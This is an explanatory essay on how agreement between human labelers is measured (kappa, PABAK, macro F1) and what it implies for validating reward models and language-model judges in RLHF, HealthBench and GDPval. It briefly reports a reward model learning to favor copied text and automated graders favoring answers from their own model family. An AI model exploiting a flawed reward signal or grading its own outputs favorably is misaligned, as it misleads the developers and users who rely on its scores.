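# How often expert labelers agree, and what their disagreement means for automated graders

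## How agreement between labelers is measured

Inter-rater agreement is how closely people's labels match when they label the same items independently. Medical researchers have long measured it for diagnoses. AI developers now also measure it for labels on chatbot answers, because they use those labels to build and check automated graders.

An automated grader is a model or program that scores or ranks outputs in place of a person. Some graders are reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Others, usually called "judges", are general language models that receive an answer and grading instructions. Automated graders are useful because they can score large numbers of answers. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI assistants set aside a user's remembered preference when they should. Eight models each answered requests in 1,227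 pairs of situations, and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the nearly 20,000 answers.

An automated grader's scores need to be checked, usually by having people label a sample and comparing their labels with the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathers 13 studies that report how often a language-model judge agreed with human experts. The rates range from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

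Whether 83% is a good result depends on how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose that two experts agree on 73% of items. How high a grader can score against one of them is a separate question from how accurate it can be, because a grader that was always correct would still lose points wherever that expert had made a mistake. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, relays a warning against treating agreement as a hard ceiling on what a machine can do. Answering either question requires knowing what the 73% measures, because the same percentage can describe very different labelers.

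### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two labelers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it overstates the labelers' reliability because some matches happen by chance. Two people who labeled items by flipping coins would agree about half the time.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

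Chance agreement is the rate at which the two labelers would match if each kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means the labelers matched less often than expected by chance.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two labelers each read 100 pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better answer, A or B.

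| | Labeler 2 picks A | Labeler 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Labeler 1 picks B | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The two labelers agree on 40 + 33 = 73 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.73. Labeler 1 picks A on 50% of pairs and labeler 2 on 57%, so by chance both would pick A on 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.285 of the pairs and both would pick B on 0.50 × 0.43 = 0.215. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

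With two equally common labels chance agreement is always 0.50, and the formula shrinks to

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

(The table shows that only one of the two labelers needs to split evenly.) Agreement rates of 63%, 73% and 77%, all from people comparing chatbot answers, therefore become kappas of 0.26, 0.46 and 0.54. The conversion matters because studies of chatbot preferences often give percentages where medical studies give kappas. A reader who compares 73% with a radiologist's 0.46 without converting will think the radiologist is far worse.

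Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when labels are perfectly balanced. With two equally common categories, raw agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 2 × 0.80 − 1, or 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a dataset with almost the same gap, 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, but presents it as a sign of what happens when one rating category dominates.

The shortcut fails with more than two labels. If labelers can also declare a tie and the three options are equally common, chance agreement falls to one third, and 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60.

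Researchers use several measures related to kappa, most of which James defines. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales, such as grades from 1 to 5. It counts near misses as partial agreement, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the two labels or with the square of that distance. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more labelers. It takes the share of labeler pairs who agree on each item, averages this over all items, and compares the average with a chance level based on how common each label is overall. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labelers, with missing labels, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores.

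Counting near misses as agreement can change a result considerably, though less than the raw percentages suggest. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalyzed the work of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had sorted the same patient records on a four-step scale from "certain" multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same step for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, or 43%, giving a kappa of 0.208. For another 38 patients, one neurologist chose "certain" and the other "probable". Counting those as agreement raises the percentage from 43 to 68, but kappa rises only to 0.33 because a coarser scale also makes chance agreement more likely.

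### When one label dominates

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the items get the same label, even if the labelers almost always agree. Lu and colleagues had two annotators check a sample of 200 pairs of situations. One question was whether the two situations in a pair made a properly controlled comparison. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0.000.

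If one annotator accepts every pair and the other accepts 99.5% of them, they will agree on 99.5% of the pairs, whichever ones the second annotator rejects. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, so the numerator of the formula is zero, and so is kappa. On another question, whether the user's request was natural and answerable, the annotators accepted 397 and 394 of 400 situations and never rejected the same one. Their agreement was 97.75%, with a kappa of −0.010. On a further question, both answered "yes" for all 400, so kappa was zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

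The kappa of 0.000 reflects the sample more than any carelessness by the annotators. Only one pair in 200 was doubtful, which is too few to show whether the two annotators would pick out the same bad pairs if there were more of them. When the same two annotators judged whether a preference applied to a situation, they agreed on 99.25% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.985. Both labels were common in that task because PairPref is built so that the preference applies in one situation of each pair and not in the other. With labels split evenly, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 2 × 0.9925 − 1 = 0.985.

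Kappa can be low even when labelers usually agree, if nearly all their labels are the same. In Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two veterinary ophthalmologists examined 60 dogs for an inherited abnormality and marked each eye as fit for breeding or not. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%), and 52 of those matches were a "yes", but kappa was 0.18. The researchers then changed the table so that the matches split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", left the seven disagreements alone, and got a kappa of 0.77.

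"Yes" was nearly as dominant for the right eyes as for the left, yet kappa was 0.91 because the examiners disagreed on only one eye out of 58. Kappa can therefore be high when one label dominates, but it depends on a handful of items. The 95% confidence interval for the left eyes is accordingly wide, from −0.02 to 0.38.

One remedy is to apply 2 × agreement − 1 regardless of how common each label is. The result, called the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is 0.77 for the left eyes. Anyone who uses the shortcut above to convert a percentage from a lopsided dataset is computing PABAK. It is steadier than kappa, but it doesn't show how rarely the examiners picked out the same unfit eyes, which is what a breeder would most want to know. Kowalska and colleagues also calculate agreement for each label separately, and it is 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

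Using more labelers does not prevent kappa from being low when percent agreement is high. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records, and on one item they reached 97% agreement with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* treats this effect as common to all kappa-type measures.

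When one label is much more common than the other, a grader can reach high agreement by always choosing it. A program that marked every left eye "yes" without examining any would match the first ophthalmologist on 58 of 60 eyes, or 97%, while the second ophthalmologist matched the first on only 88%. The program's kappa would be zero, as it should be. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to choose among language-model judges, warns of the same problem in safety evaluations, where one label often heavily outnumbers the other. It also cautions against kappa in that setting, because the value can fall toward zero even for a grader that does well on the rare label. Separate rates for each label, or the table of counts, are a better way to assess a grader than either percent agreement or kappa.

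When a study reports both percent agreement and kappa, a reader can calculate how much agreement would be expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511, which imply a chance agreement of about 69%. If two labels had been used equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84.9% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

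### "Moderate", "substantial" and other words

Most papers that report a kappa also describe it with an adjective, usually taken from Landis and Koch. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They did not derive these limits from data. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. Even in that example, the neurologists' kappa of 0.208 falls between the top of "slight" at 0.20 and the bottom of "fair" at 0.21.

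Other authors have drawn the lines elsewhere. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* reports its results on two scales, that of Landis and Koch and a stricter one by McHugh. Here is how the two describe the same agreement between labelers who use two equally common labels:

| Percent agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | fair | minimal |
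| 73% | 0.46 | moderate | weak |
| 77% | 0.54 | moderate | weak |
| 85% | 0.70 | substantial | moderate |
| 95% | 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |

"Moderate" can thus mean 73% agreement or 85%, depending on the scale an author uses. A dominant label also distorts the adjectives, as it does the coefficient, so 88% agreement on the dogs' left eyes is "slight" in the real data and "substantial" in the rebalanced version. A reader learns more from the coefficient, the percent agreement and the frequency of each label than from the adjective.

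### Who is compared with whom

Two studies can use the same formula and still measure different things, because an agreement figure also depends on whose labels are compared.

The simplest method compares the labels of two labelers of equal standing. Neither label is treated as correct, so a mismatch means only that at least one is wrong or that the item has no single right answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses this comparison as a baseline for 54 language-model judges. Three people labeled each of 1,994 items, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 27 agreed with the people closely enough to enter the top tier, and several scored slightly above the human average, at up to 0.813.

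Agreement between a labeler and an expert is calculated the same way as agreement between two labelers, but it is interpreted differently. The scorer treats the expert's label as correct, which makes it the reference label, and counts every mismatch as the labeler's error. This is fair only to the extent that the expert is right. The 66% to 96% figures in the healthcare review are of this kind, with a language model as the labeler.

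A majority vote or a panel's joint decision can also serve as the reference. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three language-model judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. The kappas were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. These numbers are not directly comparable to the agreement between two individuals, because a vote cancels out some of the individual labelers' mistakes.

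Measured agreement can vary with the comparison used, even when the labelers are equally skilled. Suppose that every labeler chooses between two labels, is right on 80% of items, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 68% of items. A labeler from outside a group of three agrees with the group's majority on about 74%, while a labeler in the group agrees with it on 84%, because their own vote counts toward the majority. A grader that agrees with the majority on 74% of items is therefore doing no better than these labelers, even though they agree with each other on only 68%. Comparing the grader with the 84% figure would be unfair to it, because its own vote isn't part of the majority.

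Finally, researchers can show a labeler the same item again after a delay and count how often the label stays the same. This repeat agreement distinguishes a labeler's own inconsistency from real differences of opinion between labelers. It requires that labelers not remember or look up their earlier answers. The two neurologists, for instance, classified the records without seeing their own earlier diagnoses. High repeat agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since a radiologist who misreads the same shadow the same way every time will score 100%.

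## Preference comparisons used to train language models

In a preference comparison, a labeler reads a request and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. Developers collect tens of thousands of these picks and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person will pick answer A over answer B:

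chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a labeler prefers, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If labelers favor the wrong qualities in answers, the scoring model learns to score those qualities highly, and the language model learns to produce them.

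Preference comparisons usually have no correct answer, so developers treat agreement between people as a sign that the labels are worth learning from. The best-known agreement rates come from four projects between 2019 and 2022. These rates are historical, because the labelers were judging the output of models far weaker than today's.

### Where the familiar figures come from

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a cheerful tone and to summarize Reddit posts, among other tasks. Workers hired through the company Scale AI labeled the data by choosing the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so two people choosing at random would agree on 25% of items. As a check, two researchers labeled each of 100 items per task. They agreed with each other on 62% of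 the story continuations and 61% of the Reddit summaries.

After correcting for chance, the 60% agreement on a choice among four options is about as good as the 73% that OpenAI researchers reached a year later on a choice between two summaries. If the options are equally common, kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47 for the four-way choice and 0.46 for the two-way choice.

The figures for the hired workers are less certain because the paper reports them inconsistently. According to its main text, the researchers agreed with the workers on 38% of story continuations and 46% of summaries. According to its appendix, the workers agreed with each other at those rates, and with the researchers on 44% of continuations and 38% of summaries. The appendix is probably right, since it lists all the comparisons together with their margins of error. On either reading, agreement involving the workers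 was much closer to chance than agreement among the researchers.

The mismatch affected the finished model. Workers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although it mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers were looking for copied text as a quick way to check a summary's accuracy. A reward model trained on such labels learns to favor copying.

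OpenAI's next summarization project tried to prevent this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labelers to match the researchers' judgments, gave them regular feedback and fired the weakest performers. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77 ± 2% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73 ± 4%. The margins are one standard error each, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that the labelers had become more reliable than the researchers.

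Both figures also come from a narrow set of pairs. All the summaries came from a single small model, because the researchers had labeled more of its output than any other model's, and the calculation left out pairs on which either person had no preference. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers on about 73% of pairs and with each other on 72%.

The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained to follow general instructions, agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group who produced none of the data agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening evidently didn't raise agreement. The test was meant to find people who could spot harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and such people don't necessarily agree with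 one another more often.

Among the projects that compared answers two at a time, Anthropic reported the lowest agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared their own labels with those of crowdworkers on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. They had given the crowdworkers little guidance and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They also chose which crowdworkers to keep based on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without checking their labels.

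The 63% may be somewhat too low for the whole dataset. The researchers suspected that the 320 examples were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. But the dataset left out pairs on which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier.

On the same 320 examples, the largest reward model, trained only to predict the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. An automated grader trained on many people's labels can average out some of their individual mistakes, so it can agree with an outside expert more often than the typical labeler does.

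Here are the figures together. The kappas assume that all options were equally common.

| Project | Who is compared | Choice | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Best of four | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues (appendix) | Workers with each other | Best of four | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | Better of two | 77% | 0.54 |
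| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | Better of two | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT | Training labelers with each other | Ranking several | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Other labelers with each other | Ranking several | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | Better of two | 63% | 0.26 |

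Excluding the four-way choices, the agreement rates range from 63% to 77%, but they measure different things. In these projects, 77% is the rate at which trained labelers agreed with researchers, the rate at which unscreened labelers agreed with each other, and, in a further test by Stiennon and colleagues, the rate at which the majority of three labelers agreed with researchers. The rates between labelers are the relevant ones for judging whether a reward model predicts hired labelers as well as another labeler would. Those between labelers and researchers are useful for judging whether the labels capture what the developers wanted.

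### Close pairs and clear pairs

How often the same people agree under the same instructions depends on which answers they compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed on only about 65% of pairs when both summaries were random variations from a single tuned model, but on about 80% when one summary came from a model without that tuning and the other from the person who wrote the post.

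The labelers agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed with each other. This figure can be a sign that much of the disagreement came from things one person had overlooked and the other could point out. But it isn't comparable to the other figures, because the labels were no longer independent. Discussion can also produce agreement when one person gives way.

Agreement can vary widely from one pair to another. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at pairs from the same summarization dataset that each had many labelers. In one pair, two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip got 11 votes each. In another, all 22 labelers chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man, and the other summary contained a sentence that made little sense.

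Two people drawn at random from the 22 would agree 48% of the time on the first pair and 100% on the second. A dataset made up half of each kind would have an agreement rate of 74%, close to the familiar 73%. If labelers instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, the rate would also be 73%. An average agreement rate therefore cannot distinguish a dataset in which half the pairs have no better answer, as far as the labelers can tell, from one in which every pair has a clear favorite that some people miss.

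Agreement rates measured on older models may not apply to current ones. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when they tested it only on pairs in which both answers scored highly. They gave several possible reasons, including that good answers are harder to tell apart. If people also have more trouble telling good answers apart, labelers would agree less as models improve, unless developers deliberately pair strong answers with weak ones.

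### What the labeler has to decide

Labelers may also disagree because a single choice makes them weigh several qualities against each other. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while the other covers everything but gets a detail wrong. Ziegler and colleagues found that even they had trouble making such choices consistently. They suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

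In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler change by asking labelers about helpfulness and safety separately. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Detailed instructions would be more helpful to that user, but a refusal would be safer. Labelers who must pick one overall winner have to decide which quality matters more, and they may disagree.

When crowdworkers gave one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If the two labels were equally common, these rates would correspond to kappas of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33. The improvement is modest, and about a third of the separate judgments still differed. Even with separate questions, someone must decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In this project,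 the developers made that decision during training.

In the same experiment, researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions, compared with under 80% of those from the single question. They probably saw each label and approved it if they found it defensible, which is a looser standard than choosing it themselves. The 90% is very unlikely to be the rate at which a researcher labeling independently would have made the same choice. If two crowdworkers each differed from a researcher on no more than 10% of pairs, they could differ from each other on no more than 20%, yet these crowdworkers differed on more than 30%.

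Labelers can also score each answer on its own. OpenAI had tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons, partly because two good labelers could use the scale differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared the two methods. In their study, 33 people on a graduate computer science course labeled 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with two people on each pair. The same people rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair or declared no preference.

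Neither method was clearly more reliable. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, which also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. People were also not very consistent with themselves. The preference implied by a person's two ratings matched that person's direct choice on 60% of pairs, while two different people making direct choices matched on 59%. Because the question changed, this doesn't test whether people would answer the same question the same way twice, but it suggests that an individual's preference is less settled than a recorded label makes it look. Similarly, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one dataset, the typical labeler gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar requests they rated.

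The pairs that caused strong disagreement also changed with the method. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual pair. The evidence is limited because, with only two people per pair, one person's slip can produce a strong disagreement. The unanimous vote of 22 labelers shows that at least some pairs are clear to almost everyone.

### Removing disagreement before measuring it

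Recent datasets can look far more reliable than older ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports weighted kappas of 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for programming and 0.857 for requests in languages other than English. The chip company NVIDIA released the dataset, which has more than 40,000 pairs. Labelers for the three specialized parts needed a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in the language.

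However, the researchers calculated the kappas after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people labeled each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept only the three labels that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. They credit the high kappas partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

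Suppose five people label each pair A or B by flipping a coin. At least three of the five labels will always match, so keeping the three closest produces 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the labels contain no information about which response is better.

HelpSteer3-Preference uses a finer scale, so its filter doesn't guarantee perfect agreement, but it does guarantee a high kappa. With squared penalties, weighted kappa is

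weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between labels on the same pair) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

If three labels lie within two points of each other, their average squared gap is at most 8/3, or 2.67, which occurs when two labels are identical and the third is two points away. The squared gap expected by chance is twice the variance of the scores. Their standard deviation in the dataset is 1.95, so this is about 2 × 1.95² = 7.6. Kappa therefore cannot be lower than about 1 − 2.67/7.6 = 0.65, however often the original labelers disagreed. The reported overall value of 0.890 is above this minimum, but it cannot be compared with the 0.46 for OpenAI's researchers, from whose labels only ties were removed.

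Labelers disagreed about as much on other languages as on general requests, even though kappa was lower for other languages. Working backward from the published values, the average squared gap between labels on the same pair was about 0.83 for other languages and 0.87 for general requests. Labelers used the ends of the scale less often for other languages, which makes the gap expected by chance smaller and so lowers kappa.

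The 720 relabeled Anthropic pairs are a useful contrast because Dsouza and Kovatchev report agreement both before and after filtering. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2 and removed pairs on which the two people's scores were far apart:

| Pairs included | Weighted kappa of scores | Same choice (A, B or no preference) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 59% |
| Without gaps of 4 points | 0.51 | 61% |
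| Without gaps of 3 or 4 points | 0.72 | 67% |

With the same labelers and the same judgments, removing about 13% of the pairs raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, or from "moderate" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Leaving out ties has a similar effect, and its size can be calculated from the same data. The two people gave the same response on 59% of pairs and chose opposite answers on 19%. On the remaining 22%, exactly one of them had no preference. Since "no preference" made up 20% of all responses, both must have given it on about 9% of pairs. That leaves 69% of pairs on which both people picked an answer, and they picked the same one on 50 of every 69, so leaving out ties raises agreement from 59% to 72%. OpenAI's trained labelers also agreed with each other 72% of the time in 2020, although these students had deliberately vague instructions and were judging a different kind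 of text.

Two papers from 2025 report higher figures. In *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic method for generating preference data, people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 randomly selected pairs. Language models labeling such pairs agreed with each other on more than 90%, but this doesn't show that the models are more accurate, because similar models can make the same errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports human agreement of 86%, but this is the rate at which people endorsed the labels on pairs that two reward models had chosen to keep. The rate was 69% when a single older reward model chose the pairs. Both rates measure how well the filter works, not how often two people would agree.

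Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

Gooding and Mansoor tested this by training four reward models on 2,000 summary pairs each. The four sets were the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement, and a random selection. The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst at predicting labels on new pairs, and the one trained on the balanced range was the best. The balanced set likely worked better than the high-agreement set because pairs everyone agrees on often differ in obvious ways, so a model learns little from them about finer differences.

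The models' scores also reflected different qualities. Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model trained on high-agreement pairs matched the experts' ratings of factual consistency much more closely than the one trained on the balanced range, at 0.75 against 0.35. For relevance, meaning whether a summary selected the important content, the model trained on the balanced range matched the experts more closely, at 0.74 against 0.51.

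## Professionals grading the answers of AI systems

Crowdworkers can say which of two summaries they prefer, but few can tell whether a drug dose or a financial forecast is right. Developers who want to test AI systems on professional work therefore hire professionals to grade the answers, which is slow and expensive. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) paid senior doctors in Rwanda $9.17 for each question and answer they graded. The researchers estimated that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

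An automated grader would be far cheaper, so researchers have compared its agreement with a professional to the agreement between two professionals.

### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, in fields that include law, nursing and real estate. Seven AI models attempted 220 of the tasks. Professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's and chose the better one or declared a tie. They weren't told which was which, but they could sometimes recognize a model by its style. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and three professionals graded each piece of AI work.

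A preference for the AI's work scores 1, a preference for the human's scores 0, and a tie scores 0.5. Agreement on one comparison is

agreement = 1 − |score from one grader − score from the other|

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Averaged over all comparisons, two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, which it built on GPT-5, agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time. The comparison is fair in that both figures match a grader with one professional at a time. But both leave out 12 tasks that the automated grader could not grade reliably, such as those that required internet access.

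A grader that picked a side by flipping a coin would score exactly 50% on this measure, however many ties the professionals declared. The professionals beat the coin by 20.8 points and the automated grader beat it by 15.7, so the grader lacks about a quarter of the professionals' advantage. (Two graders who give the same mix of scores agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so the professionals' kappa is at most 0.42.)

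Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Part of the effect is also due to chance, since random choices match more often when one side usually wins. Professionals preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's only 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random at that rate would agree on 78% of comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39.0% of the time, they would agree on 52%. The overall agreement rate of 70.8% therefore depends on which models were tested, and it would probably be lower for models whose work is as good as the professionals'.

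The automated grader also agreed less with professionals when it graded work by the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models tend to favor their own answers. A grader with this bias could rank models incorrectly even if, on average, it agreed with professionals as often as another professional would.

OpenAI also had other professionals review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's, so many of the original comparisons were probably close. The reviewers knew that GPT-5 had lost, which may have made them more willing to accept the original verdict.

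### Marking answers against written criteria

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses written criteria instead of an overall verdict. A physician reads a health conversation, an AI system's answer and one criterion, then marks whether the answer meets the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion, and 94% of these combinations have marks from exactly two physicians.

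The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Across the test's seven themes, the rate ranged from 19.2% for hedging (how an answer handles uncertainty) to 30.0% for seeking context, and it was 25.8% for emergency referrals.

Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, compared with 70.8% in GDPval, but 77% of all the marks were "met". Two physicians marking at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases, so kappa is only about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36.

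OpenAI scored its automated grader with a measure called macro F1, which gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. For each label,

F1 = 2 × (cases that both graders gave the label) / (cases the first gave it + cases the second gave it)

and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". A program that marked every criterion "met" would match 77% of the physicians' marks, almost as many as a second physician would. Its macro F1 would be only 0.44, because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

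When two graders use "met" equally often, macro F1 has a simple relation to kappa:

macro F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

The physicians' kappa of 0.36 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.68. The automated grader, the language model GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians. By this rough estimate, which pools all the themes, it agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would. OpenAI reached the same conclusion and reported the same range of agreement, 55% to 75%, among physicians and between physicians and the model.

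Borgohain and Mariathas report that macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, which corresponds to kappas of roughly 0.14 to 0.46. On the themes where physicians agreed least, a grader could agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still be only slightly better than chance.

Few of the disagreements came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Removing the marks of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. In a statistical breakdown, differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the other 81.8% as noise in how physicians judged particular cases, but this overstates the noise because that share also includes real differences between answers. For example, if both physicians mark one answer "met"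 and another "not met" on the same criterion, they agree completely, but the difference between the two answers still counts toward the 81.8%.

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

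Borgohain and Mariathas infer that more complete test conversations could reduce disagreement. The gain would probably be modest, since the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also did not adjust for differences in the criteria, and physicians may have been applying harder ones to the incomplete conversations. In addition, a complete conversation can't be used to test whether an AI system asks for details it needs.

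### Scoring answers on a scale

Physicians agree less often when they must also say how good an answer is. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians grade 200 AI outputs (including answers to patients' questions, medical images and letters between doctors) and 50 replies that physicians had posted on Reddit. Three or four clinicians graded each item on ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, using four ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "not applicable".

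Two clinicians chose the same option between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of task. When the researchers merged the two favorable ratings into one category and the two unfavorable ratings into another, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, so many of the differences were about how strongly to approve or disapprove. On the remaining 20% to 41% of ratings, the two clinicians disagreed about whether the output was acceptable or whether the question applied to it.

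The study also reports Gwet's AC2, an agreement coefficient that is less sensitive than kappa to one rating being much more common than the others. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. These values look high next to the exact agreement because AC2 gives generous credit for near misses. With squared penalties on a four-point scale, a one-step difference receives a ninth of the maximum penalty, so "agree" and "strongly agree" count as 89% agreement.

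The tool's instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. Clinicians had to imagine an expert's answer before they rated the real one, and 8 of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" that they could. Clinicians who imagined different answers could follow the same instructions and still give different ratings. Carelessness or unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the low agreement, because all 15 were investigators on the study, and the team held meetings to explain the tool when it thought they were necessary.

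Cornelisse and colleagues' results bear on how to build an automated grader, though they did not test one. Tuning a grader to reproduce one clinician's exact ratings would train it on distinctions that a second clinician often draws differently. The merged ratings are a more reliable target, but they carry less information.

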